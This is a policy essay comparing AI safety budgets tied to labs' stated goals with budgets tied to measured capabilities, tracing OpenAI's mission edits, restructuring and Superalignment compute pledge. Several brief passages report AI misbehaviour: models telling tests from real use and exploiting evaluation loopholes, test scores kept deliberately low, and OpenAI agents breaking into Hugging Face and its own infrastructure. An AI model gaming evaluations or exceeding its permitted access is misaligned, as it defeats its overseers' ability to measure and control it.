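# Should AI Safety Investment Follow a Lab's Stated Goals or Its Measured Capabilities?

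## What the two rules are and where they disagree

AI safety investment is the money, staff and computing power spent on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend), monitoring of systems in use, and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. An AI company decides how much to invest when it divides up staff and chips for the coming months, and charitable funders and regulators face a version of the same decision from outside. None of them can observe the right amount directly, so each needs an observable signal that rises when safety investment should rise.

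The *goals rule* bases a company's safety investment on its stated goals, meaning what it publicly says it aims to build or promises to do. The *capability rule* bases that investment on the company's capability trajectory, meaning the level of its AI capabilities over time, including how fast they are changing and where the trend points. If a company announced that it was building superhuman AI, the goals rule would require a large safety budget at once, while the capability rule would require little spending until the company's models were good or at least getting good quickly.

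### Frontier labs and their compute

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists five developers that probably have the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the labs' work into two broad categories, engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, running the infrastructure and overseeing training, while research involves choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next.

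The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make a model in stages. In *pretraining*, they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections inside the network whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't yet adapted to a particular use. Post-training then adapts the model for use. A main technique is *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalize outputs they don't. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, on whether the answer is right. Developers can do safety work at any stage, from removing dangerous knowledge from the training data to monitoring how the finished system behaves, and all of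 it needs people or chips that the lab could have used for something else.

Chips are the tighter constraint. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) defines compute as the processing power, networking and storage that companies need to train AI models and run them for users, largely on graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Supply was still tight, and the hourly price of GPU time rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

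Computing capacity is scarce even inside Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that frontier research at Google DeepMind gets first claim on capacity, which can limit near-term cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Yet earlier in the year, Google's own researchers were queueing for chips that the company also sells to outsiders, The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reported. Former employees quoted in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) recalled that meaningful projects needed much less compute until fairly recently, because models were smaller. SpaceX now makes more than half its money renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google, writes Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.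 So when a lab uses an hour of chip time for a safety experiment, it gives up an hour it could have used to build a stronger model, serve paying customers or rent to a competitor. The shortage is uneven, though. Brokers' accounts in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggest that some startups committed to more capacity than they needed.

### A share of what?

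With totals growing this fast, a fixed sum soon becomes a small part of the whole. A more useful measure is the *safety share*, which is safety investment as a fraction of a stated total. Even if the share stays constant, the safety budget grows with the total. Five percent of OpenAI's compute would have been 5,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 85,000 two years later.

If safety spending is set as a percentage of compute spending, the choice of which compute to count can matter more than the percentage. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A 10 percent safety share would be $500 million if it were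 based on all R&D compute, but $50 million if it were based on final runs alone. Final runs accounted for 23 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. They were a minority of the spending at all three companies, but the sample is too small and the error bars too wide to establish a typical ratio.

Labs also don't control all the compute their models run on. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run partly on services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Epoch AI roughly estimates that counting it would raise either lab's total by about a quarter. A tenth of that larger total would be about an eighth of the compute the lab can redirect.

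Another question is what to count as safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications, which leaves out unpublished work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, uses staff numbers, which leave out chips. A share of compute is at least easy to administer once someone has defined it. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from the research institute Ai2, describes how the institute divides its chips among projects using software that applies time budgets and fair-share rules. A lab could give safety research a similar budget.

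### Reading a goal

A lab's stated goals are of two kinds. An *aim* is what the lab wants to build. A *promise of restraint* is a commitment not to do something or to set aside a certain amount of resources, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research.

A single company's stated goals can be read in several ways. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a public purpose written into its founding legal document, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." This aim has some legal force, but it's hard to see how anyone could turn it into a number.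 In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds a more specific aim in the same filing, reading the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, of the kind that more than 1,200 lab employees have petitioned for, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Someone applying a goals rule could grade Anthropic as benign, extremely ambitious or willing to hold back, depending on which sentence they picked.

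Aims and promises also affect a lab's required safety budget differently. An aim needs a formula to turn it into a budget, and a more ambitious aim should produce a larger one. A promise to spend 20 percent already sets the budget, so the rule only has to hold the lab to it, and the remaining problem is enforcement. A lab that promises not to build something, such as self-improving systems, can reasonably ask for a lower requirement. If it later drops the promise, it will have had the lower requirement without giving up anything in return.

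### Reading a trajectory

"Trajectory" is also ambiguous. It can mean the present level of capability, the rate of change, or the level forecast for a later date. Capability is often measured by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, its Claude models went from tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Here the level is 12 hours, and the rate across the industry was a doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. The forecast was that during 2026 models would become able to do tasks that take a person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

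These readings can lead to different budgets. Suppose two labs are both at 12 hours, but one lab's figure doubles every four months and the other's every seven. A year later, the faster lab is at 96 hours, or twelve working days, and the slower one is at about 39 hours, or five working days. If the rule uses the present level, both labs must budget the same amount today.

The level is the easiest of these to establish. A rate depends on the window over which it is measured. The Claude figures imply a doubling in under three months during the first year and in four months during the second. A projection also requires assuming that the trend will hold. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but does not rule it out, and Epoch AI argues that compute at the top labs cannot keep growing at its recent pace for many more years unless the economy changes dramatically.

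### The general form of a rule

Both policies have the same skeleton:

safety share = *f*(signal)

Either rule needs four parts to be usable. A *measuring instrument* produces the reading. For the goals rule, it might be a panel that grades charters, roadmaps and filings for ambition, and for the capability rule, a test such as the time horizon. The *formula*, *f*, converts the reading into the share a lab must spend on safety. It could be a step, with a higher share above a set threshold, or a slope. With a slope, for instance, a lab might owe 5 percent at a time horizon of one hour and two percentage points more for each doubling, so a lab with 16-hour models would owe 13 percent. A *checker* confirms both the reading and the spending. A *revision clause* sets out when and how to replace a part that no longer works.

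The revision clause matters because models quickly reach the top scores on AI tests. Anthropic reports that on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, models went from scores in the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, they went from about 20 percent to near the maximum in fifteen months. When the evaluator METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could report only that the model managed "at least" 16 hours, because its longest tasks were about that length. A budget tied to any of these scores would have stopped rising while the models kept improving. The following sections examine the parts of the rule, beginning with stated goals as a signal.

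### Four invented labs

Four hypothetical labs each spend $2 billion a year on research compute. Under either rule, the safety share is 25 percent for a high reading and 5 percent for a low one. Declared ambition counts as high if the lab says it is building AI that can design its own successor, and low if it says it makes office software. Capability counts as high if the lab's best model has a time horizon above eight hours.

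| Lab | Declared ambition | Time horizon | Owed under the goals rule | Owed under the capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | High | 16 hours | $500 million | $500 million |
| Birch | High | 2 hours | $500 million | $100 million |
| Cedar | Low | 16 hours | $100 million | $500 million |
| Dogwood | Low | 30 minutes | $100 million | $100 million |

Alder owes the same amount under both rules, as does Dogwood. The amounts for Birch and Cedar each differ by $400 million, in opposite directions. The four labs together owe $1.2 billion under either rule, so the choice of rule here changes only how much each lab pays. How much that matters in practice depends on how many real labs resemble Birch or Cedar.

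Birch's case can be argued either way. Safety research has a *lead time*, a delay between starting the work and having a usable result, so a lab rushing to build something dangerous should perhaps start the research before the dangerous system exists. But Birch may be exaggerating its ambition to attract investors, and experiments on weak models may reveal little about strong ones. Cedar is a stronger argument against the goals rule, because a model that can do two days of skilled work unaided can cause the same harm whether its maker says it is building superintelligence or spreadsheet software.

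If Birch's time horizon doubles every four months, it will reach eight hours in eight months and 16 hours in a year. A capability rule based on the level projected a year ahead would therefore charge Birch $500 million now, and the two rules would disagree only about Cedar. Dogwood, at the same pace, would reach four hours in a year and stay in the low group. A reasonably accurate forecast can thus provide most of the early warning that makes the goals rule attractive.

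The labs would respond to either rule. Birch could save $400 million a year under the goals rule by rewriting its mission statement. To save as much under the capability rule, Cedar would have to keep its best model away from the testers or get it to score badly, which is harder but still quite possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which could hide dangerous capabilities even when the lab isn't trying to cheat.

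### Who sets the budget

In the example, whoever applies the rule can see both columns of readings, but in reality a lab, an outside funder and a regulator see different information.

The lab has the most information, because it can test unreleased models and knows how much its systems are speeding up its research, which, as Anthropic points out, public benchmarks cannot show. It can also move chips from one team to another without anyone's permission. Its stated goal gives it little evidence, because it already knows what it intends. But the lab bears the consequences of whatever it decides, and its rivals may not do the same.

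An outside funder, such as a foundation that pays for academic safety research, relies on public statements, published papers and *external trackers*, which are capability measures that someone other than the lab produces or checks. It usually can't calculate a lab's safety share because companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. The best source Denain and Wu have found so far is stock-market filings. This gap may matter less to a funder whose grants produce research that every lab can use, since it mainly needs to know how capable the strongest systems are, not whether they belong to Alder or Cedar.

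A regulator has to treat labs alike and defend its readings if a lab objects. It may have legal powers to demand information, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. A mission statement is at least public and dated. If Cedar kept its 16-hour model for its own staff and sold a weaker one, a regulator without access to the internal model would give Cedar a low reading under both rules and ask it for $100 million.

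## How lab goals have changed and what they still predict

A goals rule works only if outsiders can use a lab's stated goals to help predict its later conduct. The usual objection is that labs change. A nonprofit may become a business, or a lab may remove a ban on weapons work from its website, and a safety budget tied to the old text is then no longer justified. Labs have edited their documents many times since 2015, but those edits should not all affect a budget in the same way.

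A lab can change its aim, keep the aim but drop a constraint such as a promise of restraint, or reword a text without changing either. Under a goals rule, a changed aim should lead to a recalculated budget, a dropped constraint should cancel any discount given for it, and a rewording should have no effect. Telling these cases apart usually requires comparing the text with what the lab was already doing.

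### OpenAI's founding statement and charter

OpenAI has the longest record. In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

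The wording of OpenAI's 2015 statement has changed. On OpenAI's website, it now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy of the press release in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, has "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words from OpenAI's site a day later. The page still carries its 2015 date and has no note of an edit. Removing "safely" probably didn't affect what OpenAI did, but anyone grading labs on their published goals would need to keep dated copies, because a lab can change the text without noting it.

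In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI stated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also said it would try to build such systems itself. This was more ambitious than its earlier goal of advancing digital intelligence, and is the closest OpenAI has come to changing its aim.

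The charter also loosened OpenAI's promise about publishing, saying that the company now expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI did become less open. In 2019 it delayed the release of the full GPT-2 language model, and in 2023 it described GPT-4 without giving the model's size or training data. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes in *Our principles* that the worry about releasing GPT-2 was "misplaced" in retrospect, though it led the company to its present practice of releasing systems in stages.

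The new promise, known as the *stop-and-assist* clause, is one of the more striking promises of restraint a lab has made. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, and because it would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise.

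### The mission on the tax form

American nonprofits must describe their mission in their tax return each year, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's wording for 2016 through 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. The 2018 return dropped a sentence about openly sharing plans and capabilities. In 2021, "digital intelligence" became "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and the stated aim changed from helping the world build safe AI to OpenAI developing and deploying it itself. The 2022 return added the word "safely" before "benefits humanity". The 2024 return cut the statement to one sentence, which says the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

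The deletion of "safely", which drew most of the attention, is weak evidence that OpenAI's aim changed. Willison's record shows that the word first appeared in the filings in 2022, contrary to Fortune's (2026) report that it had been in every earlier one, although the filings had mentioned safe AI in other phrases since 2016. The short sentence was also not new, since it closely matches the mission in the 2018 charter, which OpenAI had been using for six years.

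The same cut removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been out of date for years. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. That July, it explained that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus", so it would license technology to Microsoft instead (quoted in Willison, 2026). It launched ChatGPT in 2022 and began selling subscriptions a few months later. A regulator who relied on the tax returns would have learned of OpenAI's commercial shift about five years late.

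OpenAI had replaced the old limit with others. In 2023, it cited two features of its structure as safeguards: the stop-and-assist clause and a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, when it moved to ordinary shares.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described the change as part of a "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". When the deal closed in October, board chair Taylor (2025) justified it in *Built to benefit everyone* as giving OpenAI a simpler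 structure and the nonprofit a direct path to major resources. The nonprofit's stake was then worth about $130 billion.

The conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. On safety and security questions, its directors may consider only that mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission.

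The 2025 restructuring dropped the cap on returns but strengthened the legal basis for other constraints. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, which had fought the original plan, welcomed the mission requirement and called it "critical". None of the 28 numbered paragraphs in the agreement with California sets an amount for safety spending.

In an earlier letter, Not For Private Gain had listed the fate of the stop-and-assist clause under the new plan as unknown. California then required the company to publish the 2018 charter, which contains the clause, and under Delaware's terms the company is to use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. But the 21-day notice covers the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the list of changes that trigger the notice doesn't mention the charter.

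Six months later, in April 2026, Altman published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Stop-and-assist isn't among them. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He names no condition that would trigger this cooperation, and he doesn't commit OpenAI to giving way to anyone. He says an unpredictable future requires a company to update its positions, and he promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't explain in the document why stop-and-assist was left out.

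Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer rival. OpenAI may well behave that way, but it hadn't repealed the charter clause on stepping aside. The charter was still on its website in June, the same month OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guide its work. A rule that ties safety investment to a lab's stated goals would need some way to decide which document counts.

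Desmarais also read the new text as a retreat from AGI toward wider distribution of the technology, but OpenAI's later statements don't support this. In September its chief scientist listed the company's three "north stars" in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), and the first involves building an automated AI researcher.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Google wrote its first AI principles in 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. The principles listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates accepted international norms. In February 2025 Google replaced the list with more general promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Its executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the change by citing global competition for AI leadership, which they thought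 democracies should win.

This is a clear case of a dropped constraint, but its effect on conduct is harder to establish. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google and Anthropic, even though Anthropic still barred certain military uses.

Meta's case is weaker. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing model weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model, was good for Meta and safer for the world. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. But Meta had never promised to release every model, and keeping a dangerous model's weights private can be the more cautious choice. A rule that treated every reversal as a bad sign would penalize Meta for a change that may have been prudent.

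xAI changed its legal form. Elon Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's, and had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. Its declared aim of understanding the universe stayed the same.

By contrast, it is hard to think of a decision that the change in Anthropic's legal purpose would affect. The 2021 version, which Willison (2026) quotes, was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later version replaces this phrase with "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

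| Change | Reason offered | Conduct | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI goes from advancing "digital intelligence" to building AGI (2018) | To influence how AGI turns out, OpenAI must be at the cutting edge | Concentrated on large-scale training | Changed aim, more ambitious |
| OpenAI stops promising to share its plans openly (2018) | Safety and security | Published less | Dropped constraint |
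| OpenAI deletes "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (2024 tax return) | None on the form | Had run a for-profit arm since 2019 | Dropped constraint, recorded late |
| OpenAI deletes "safely" (2024 tax return) | None on the form | No change traceable to the edit | Rewording |
| xAI gives up benefit corporation status (by 2024) | None in public | No visible change | Dropped constraint |
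| Google removes its list of excluded uses (2025) | Competition for AI leadership | More military work, but so did rivals | Dropped constraint |
| Meta qualifies its support for open weights (2025) | New safety concerns | The letter itself withheld no model | Weakened policy, possibly more cautious |
| OpenAI leaves stop-and-assist out of its new principles (2026) | A general need to adapt | No public case of OpenAI using the clause | Unclear, since the charter remains |

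The table shows only one changed aim, OpenAI's, which became more ambitious. Most of the other entries are limits that a lab removed or weakened while pursuing the same goal.

### The automated researcher

OpenAI's plan to automate its own research is the best evidence that a declared aim can predict conduct. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes these words and his description of the two goals as the "core thrust of our research program". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as preferring to define what an automated researcher means "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

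On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including jobs that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents' output a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Until June, agents in the research organization ran for less total time than the staff worked. About two months later, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

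OpenAI set the target, defined it and judged whether it had been met, and the word "intern" seems generous given some of the company's own figures. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. A stricter judge might have decided that the target was met later. Still, the claim was specific enough to dispute, and daily work at the company had moved a long way in the direction Altman had announced eleven months earlier.

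One resolved date can't establish that labs forecast well, and the 2028 date is still open. Other labs have the same aim with vaguer timing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier AI companies aim to automate AI research and development. It cites Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as predicting in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away". Nobody will be able to judge that prediction for some time.

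The direction of OpenAI's research has been steadier than its mission statements. Pachocki dates the decisive shift to around 2017, when several projects kept improving as OpenAI gave them more computing power. It then sought far more compute than it had planned for and increasingly organized its research around a few methods that could use it. Pachocki was writing nine years later, and people tend to remember their past as more purposeful than it was. But OpenAI already argued in its 2018 charter that it must be at the cutting edge of capabilities to influence AGI's effect on society, and Pachocki gives much the same reason for pursuing automated research now.

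The aim also affects what OpenAI doesn't do. Pachocki believes the company could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but it has not prioritized this because recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors) and automated alignment research seem more urgent. An outsider who took the roadmap seriously in 2025 could have guessed at that choice.

### Are aims steadier than promises?

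In this record, labs' ambitions to build capable AI have lasted longer than their promises of restraint. OpenAI has pursued highly capable general AI for at least eight years, through a change of legal form and repeated changes to its mission statement. Over the same period it withdrew its promise of openness, its claim to be free of financial pressure and its cap on returns. Google kept its general ambitions in AI but dropped its list of excluded uses. OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge and Anthropic's former commitment to pause, both covered later, also didn't last as written.

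Part of the explanation is that aims are easier to keep than promises. A lab can keep the aim to "benefit all of humanity" for decades because it is compatible with almost any business plan, while a promise not to make weapons is precise enough to restrict what the lab can do. The comparison might have come out differently if the labs had made vague promises and set precise aims. The research intern is the only precise aim whose date has passed.

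Money is probably the larger part of the explanation. Building more capable AI attracts capital and customers, while restraint usually loses both. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, under pressure to keep improving their models to justify the price. An aim that fits those pressures should last. OpenAI's original aim of working without any need for financial return conflicted with them, and it had lost its practical meaning by 2019 or soon after. The record therefore supports only the claim that ambitious capability aims have been reliable while investors were willing to fund them.

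Labs have kept some promises despite serious consequences. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove limits on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump announced that the federal government would stop working with the company (Fortune, 2026). Altman told OpenAI's staff that the Pentagon would accept essentially the same limits from OpenAI. Commercial pressure doesn't always make labs abandon their promises, but we would need many more cases to know how often it does.

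OpenAI also acted on its promise to slow down when it cannot make a system safe enough. In July 2026, after its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, it restricted work on a model called Astra because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59 percent. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total across the workloads OpenAI analyzed barely changed.

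### Labs whose goals and models don't match

If every ambitious lab also had strong models, it would matter little whether a rule used goals or capabilities. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest exception to that pattern. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's founding statement, started the company with two partners in June 2024. It said its only goal and product was a safe superintelligence, and it planned to sell nothing until it had built one. By April 2025 investors valued it at about $32 billion, and it had released no model. It resembled Birch, the invented lab with high ambition and weak models, except that outsiders had no measurements of its capabilities.

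A goals rule would have given Safe Superintelligence the highest safety share from its first day. That seems reasonable, because the lab planned to skip the intermediate products that normally show outsiders what a lab can do. Without those products, there would have been no public test results for a capability rule to use, perhaps until very late. In November 2025, about seventeen months after the company was founded, Sutskever said it might release systems gradually after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. The company's aim had not changed.

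Conversely, some labs have released strong models while publishing little about safety. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. At the time, DeepSeek had published no policy for handling dangerous capabilities. xAI released Grok 4 that July. The model scored at or near the top of several benchmarks, but xAI didn't publish a safety report until the following month.

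DeepSeek openly wants to build AGI, and xAI's ambitions are larger still, so neither resembles Cedar, the invented lab that builds powerful models while claiming modest aims. A rule based on how ambitious a lab's goals are would have required the high rate of safety investment from both. A rule that only held labs to their safety promises would have required almost nothing of DeepSeek, which had promised almost nothing. It would have put the heaviest duties on the labs that had volunteered the most, so the sensible course for any lab would be to stop making promises.

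### The case for reading stated goals

Labs announce their goals early. OpenAI declared in April 2018 that it would try to build AGI, more than eight years before it announced its research intern. Safety research takes time, so even an imprecise early warning is useful. Acting on that warning would also have cost little. A quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2018 would have been tiny by today's standards, so little safety money would have been wasted if the company had then failed to build anything powerful. The argument is weaker for a startup that raises billions before it has a model.

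A stated goal also gives outsiders something to use against the lab. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Without a declared public mission, the two attorneys general would have had far less ground to resist a plan to end the nonprofit's control. They got the plan changed and secured the safety committee's power to stop a release. The same words in a blog post would have given them little to work with, but these were in a charity's founding documents, and public officials had the authority to act on them.

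However, a lab can easily declare a goal and can benefit greatly from doing so. OpenAI's founding statement of 2015 was partly a recruiting notice. After setting out its goal and nonprofit structure, OpenAI added that it hoped this was "what matters most to the best in the field". In his 2026 principles, Altman also addresses another audience, attributing OpenAI's huge purchases of compute, made while its revenue is relatively small, to a belief in universal prosperity. Both statements may be sincere, but a lab that is trying to hire researchers or raise money has reason to exaggerate how much it will build and how safely, and outsiders can't easily tell which claims are exaggerated.

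A safety budget tied to those statements would instead reward labs for understating their ambition, as in Birch's case. The record so far comes from a period when labs' stated goals did not affect how much they had to spend on safety, so their goals may not stay as steady under such a rule. Labs would also tend to withhold the information that made the rule attractive. OpenAI, for example, might not have published its roadmap if doing so had increased its required safety spending.

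Funders can't tell when to spend more from a lab's stated goal alone, even if the goal is honest and steady. Under the simple rule applied to the four invented labs, OpenAI would have owed 25 percent in 2018, when its models could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the same 25 percent in 2026, when its agents were doing several times as many hours of work as its researchers. The October 2025 roadmap was more useful because it had dates and named the ability OpenAI was trying to create. A funder could have used it to decide what to start measuring, and then checked the usage, success and intervention figures OpenAI published the following September.

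## Safety budgets as promised and as measured

The best-known promise to spend a set share on safety came from OpenAI. On July 5, 2023, the company created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it hoped to solve within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem, which it called superintelligence alignment, and to do so "over the next four years". People still disagree about how much computing power OpenAI had promised and which work could count toward the 20%.

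### Twenty percent of what?

The words "to date" limit the total to what OpenAI had in July 2023, excluding chips it acquired later. People soon left out those words. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of everything the company would acquire by 2027. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

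If OpenAI's total compute multiplies by *g* each year, then after *t* years the original 20 percent is worth:

share = 20% / *g*ᵗ

Suppose OpenAI's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years the total would be 2.5³, or about 15.6, times as large, and the promised compute would fall from 20 percent of the total to about 1.3 percent (20 / 15.6). Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 imply faster growth, about fourfold a year.

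| Years after the pledge | Promised share if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Promised share if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.08% |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 total is 20,000, or roughly 1.2 percent of the later total. The July 2023 total may have been smaller than the December one, or larger, because "secured" could include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

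A constant share would have grown in proportion to the total. Read literally, the pledge required OpenAI to spend a smaller share each year while its models became more capable, which is roughly the opposite of what the capability rule would require.

The phrase "over the next four years" is ambiguous too. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, one person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024) that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

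These readings imply very different amounts of compute. If OpenAI's July 2023 stock is one unit, a fifth of it running for four years provides 0.8 unit-years of computing, while 5 percent a year adds up to 0.2. If the stock grows 2.5-fold at the end of each year, OpenAI has 1 + 2.5 + 6.25 + 15.6, or about 25.4, unit-years over the whole period. The larger reading is then 3.2 percent of the total and the smaller one 0.8 percent. Many people thought they had heard a promise of a fifth of everything OpenAI used in those years, which would be 5.1 unit-years, about 25 times the smallest reading.

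Waiting also reduces the share of compute needed to keep the promise. On the same assumptions, OpenAI could give the effort no compute for three years and then meet even the 0.8 unit-year reading with 5 percent of its compute in the fourth. It would technically have kept the pledge, but the research would have arrived too late to help with any model released in the meantime.

### What the team received

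OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. The team then had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023.

They said OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

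Kahn's sources were anonymous, several because they feared losing their OpenAI shares, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. The sources also disagreed about timing. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days, while another said the shortage had existed from the start. But Leike complained on the record, and he and the sources agree on the main point. Their accounts are good evidence that the team got much less than a fifth, though not of how much it did get.

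The sources added that Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing inside OpenAI to argue successfully for the team's chips. An announced safety budget gives outsiders very little assurance if the actual allocation depends on who attends the quarterly meeting.

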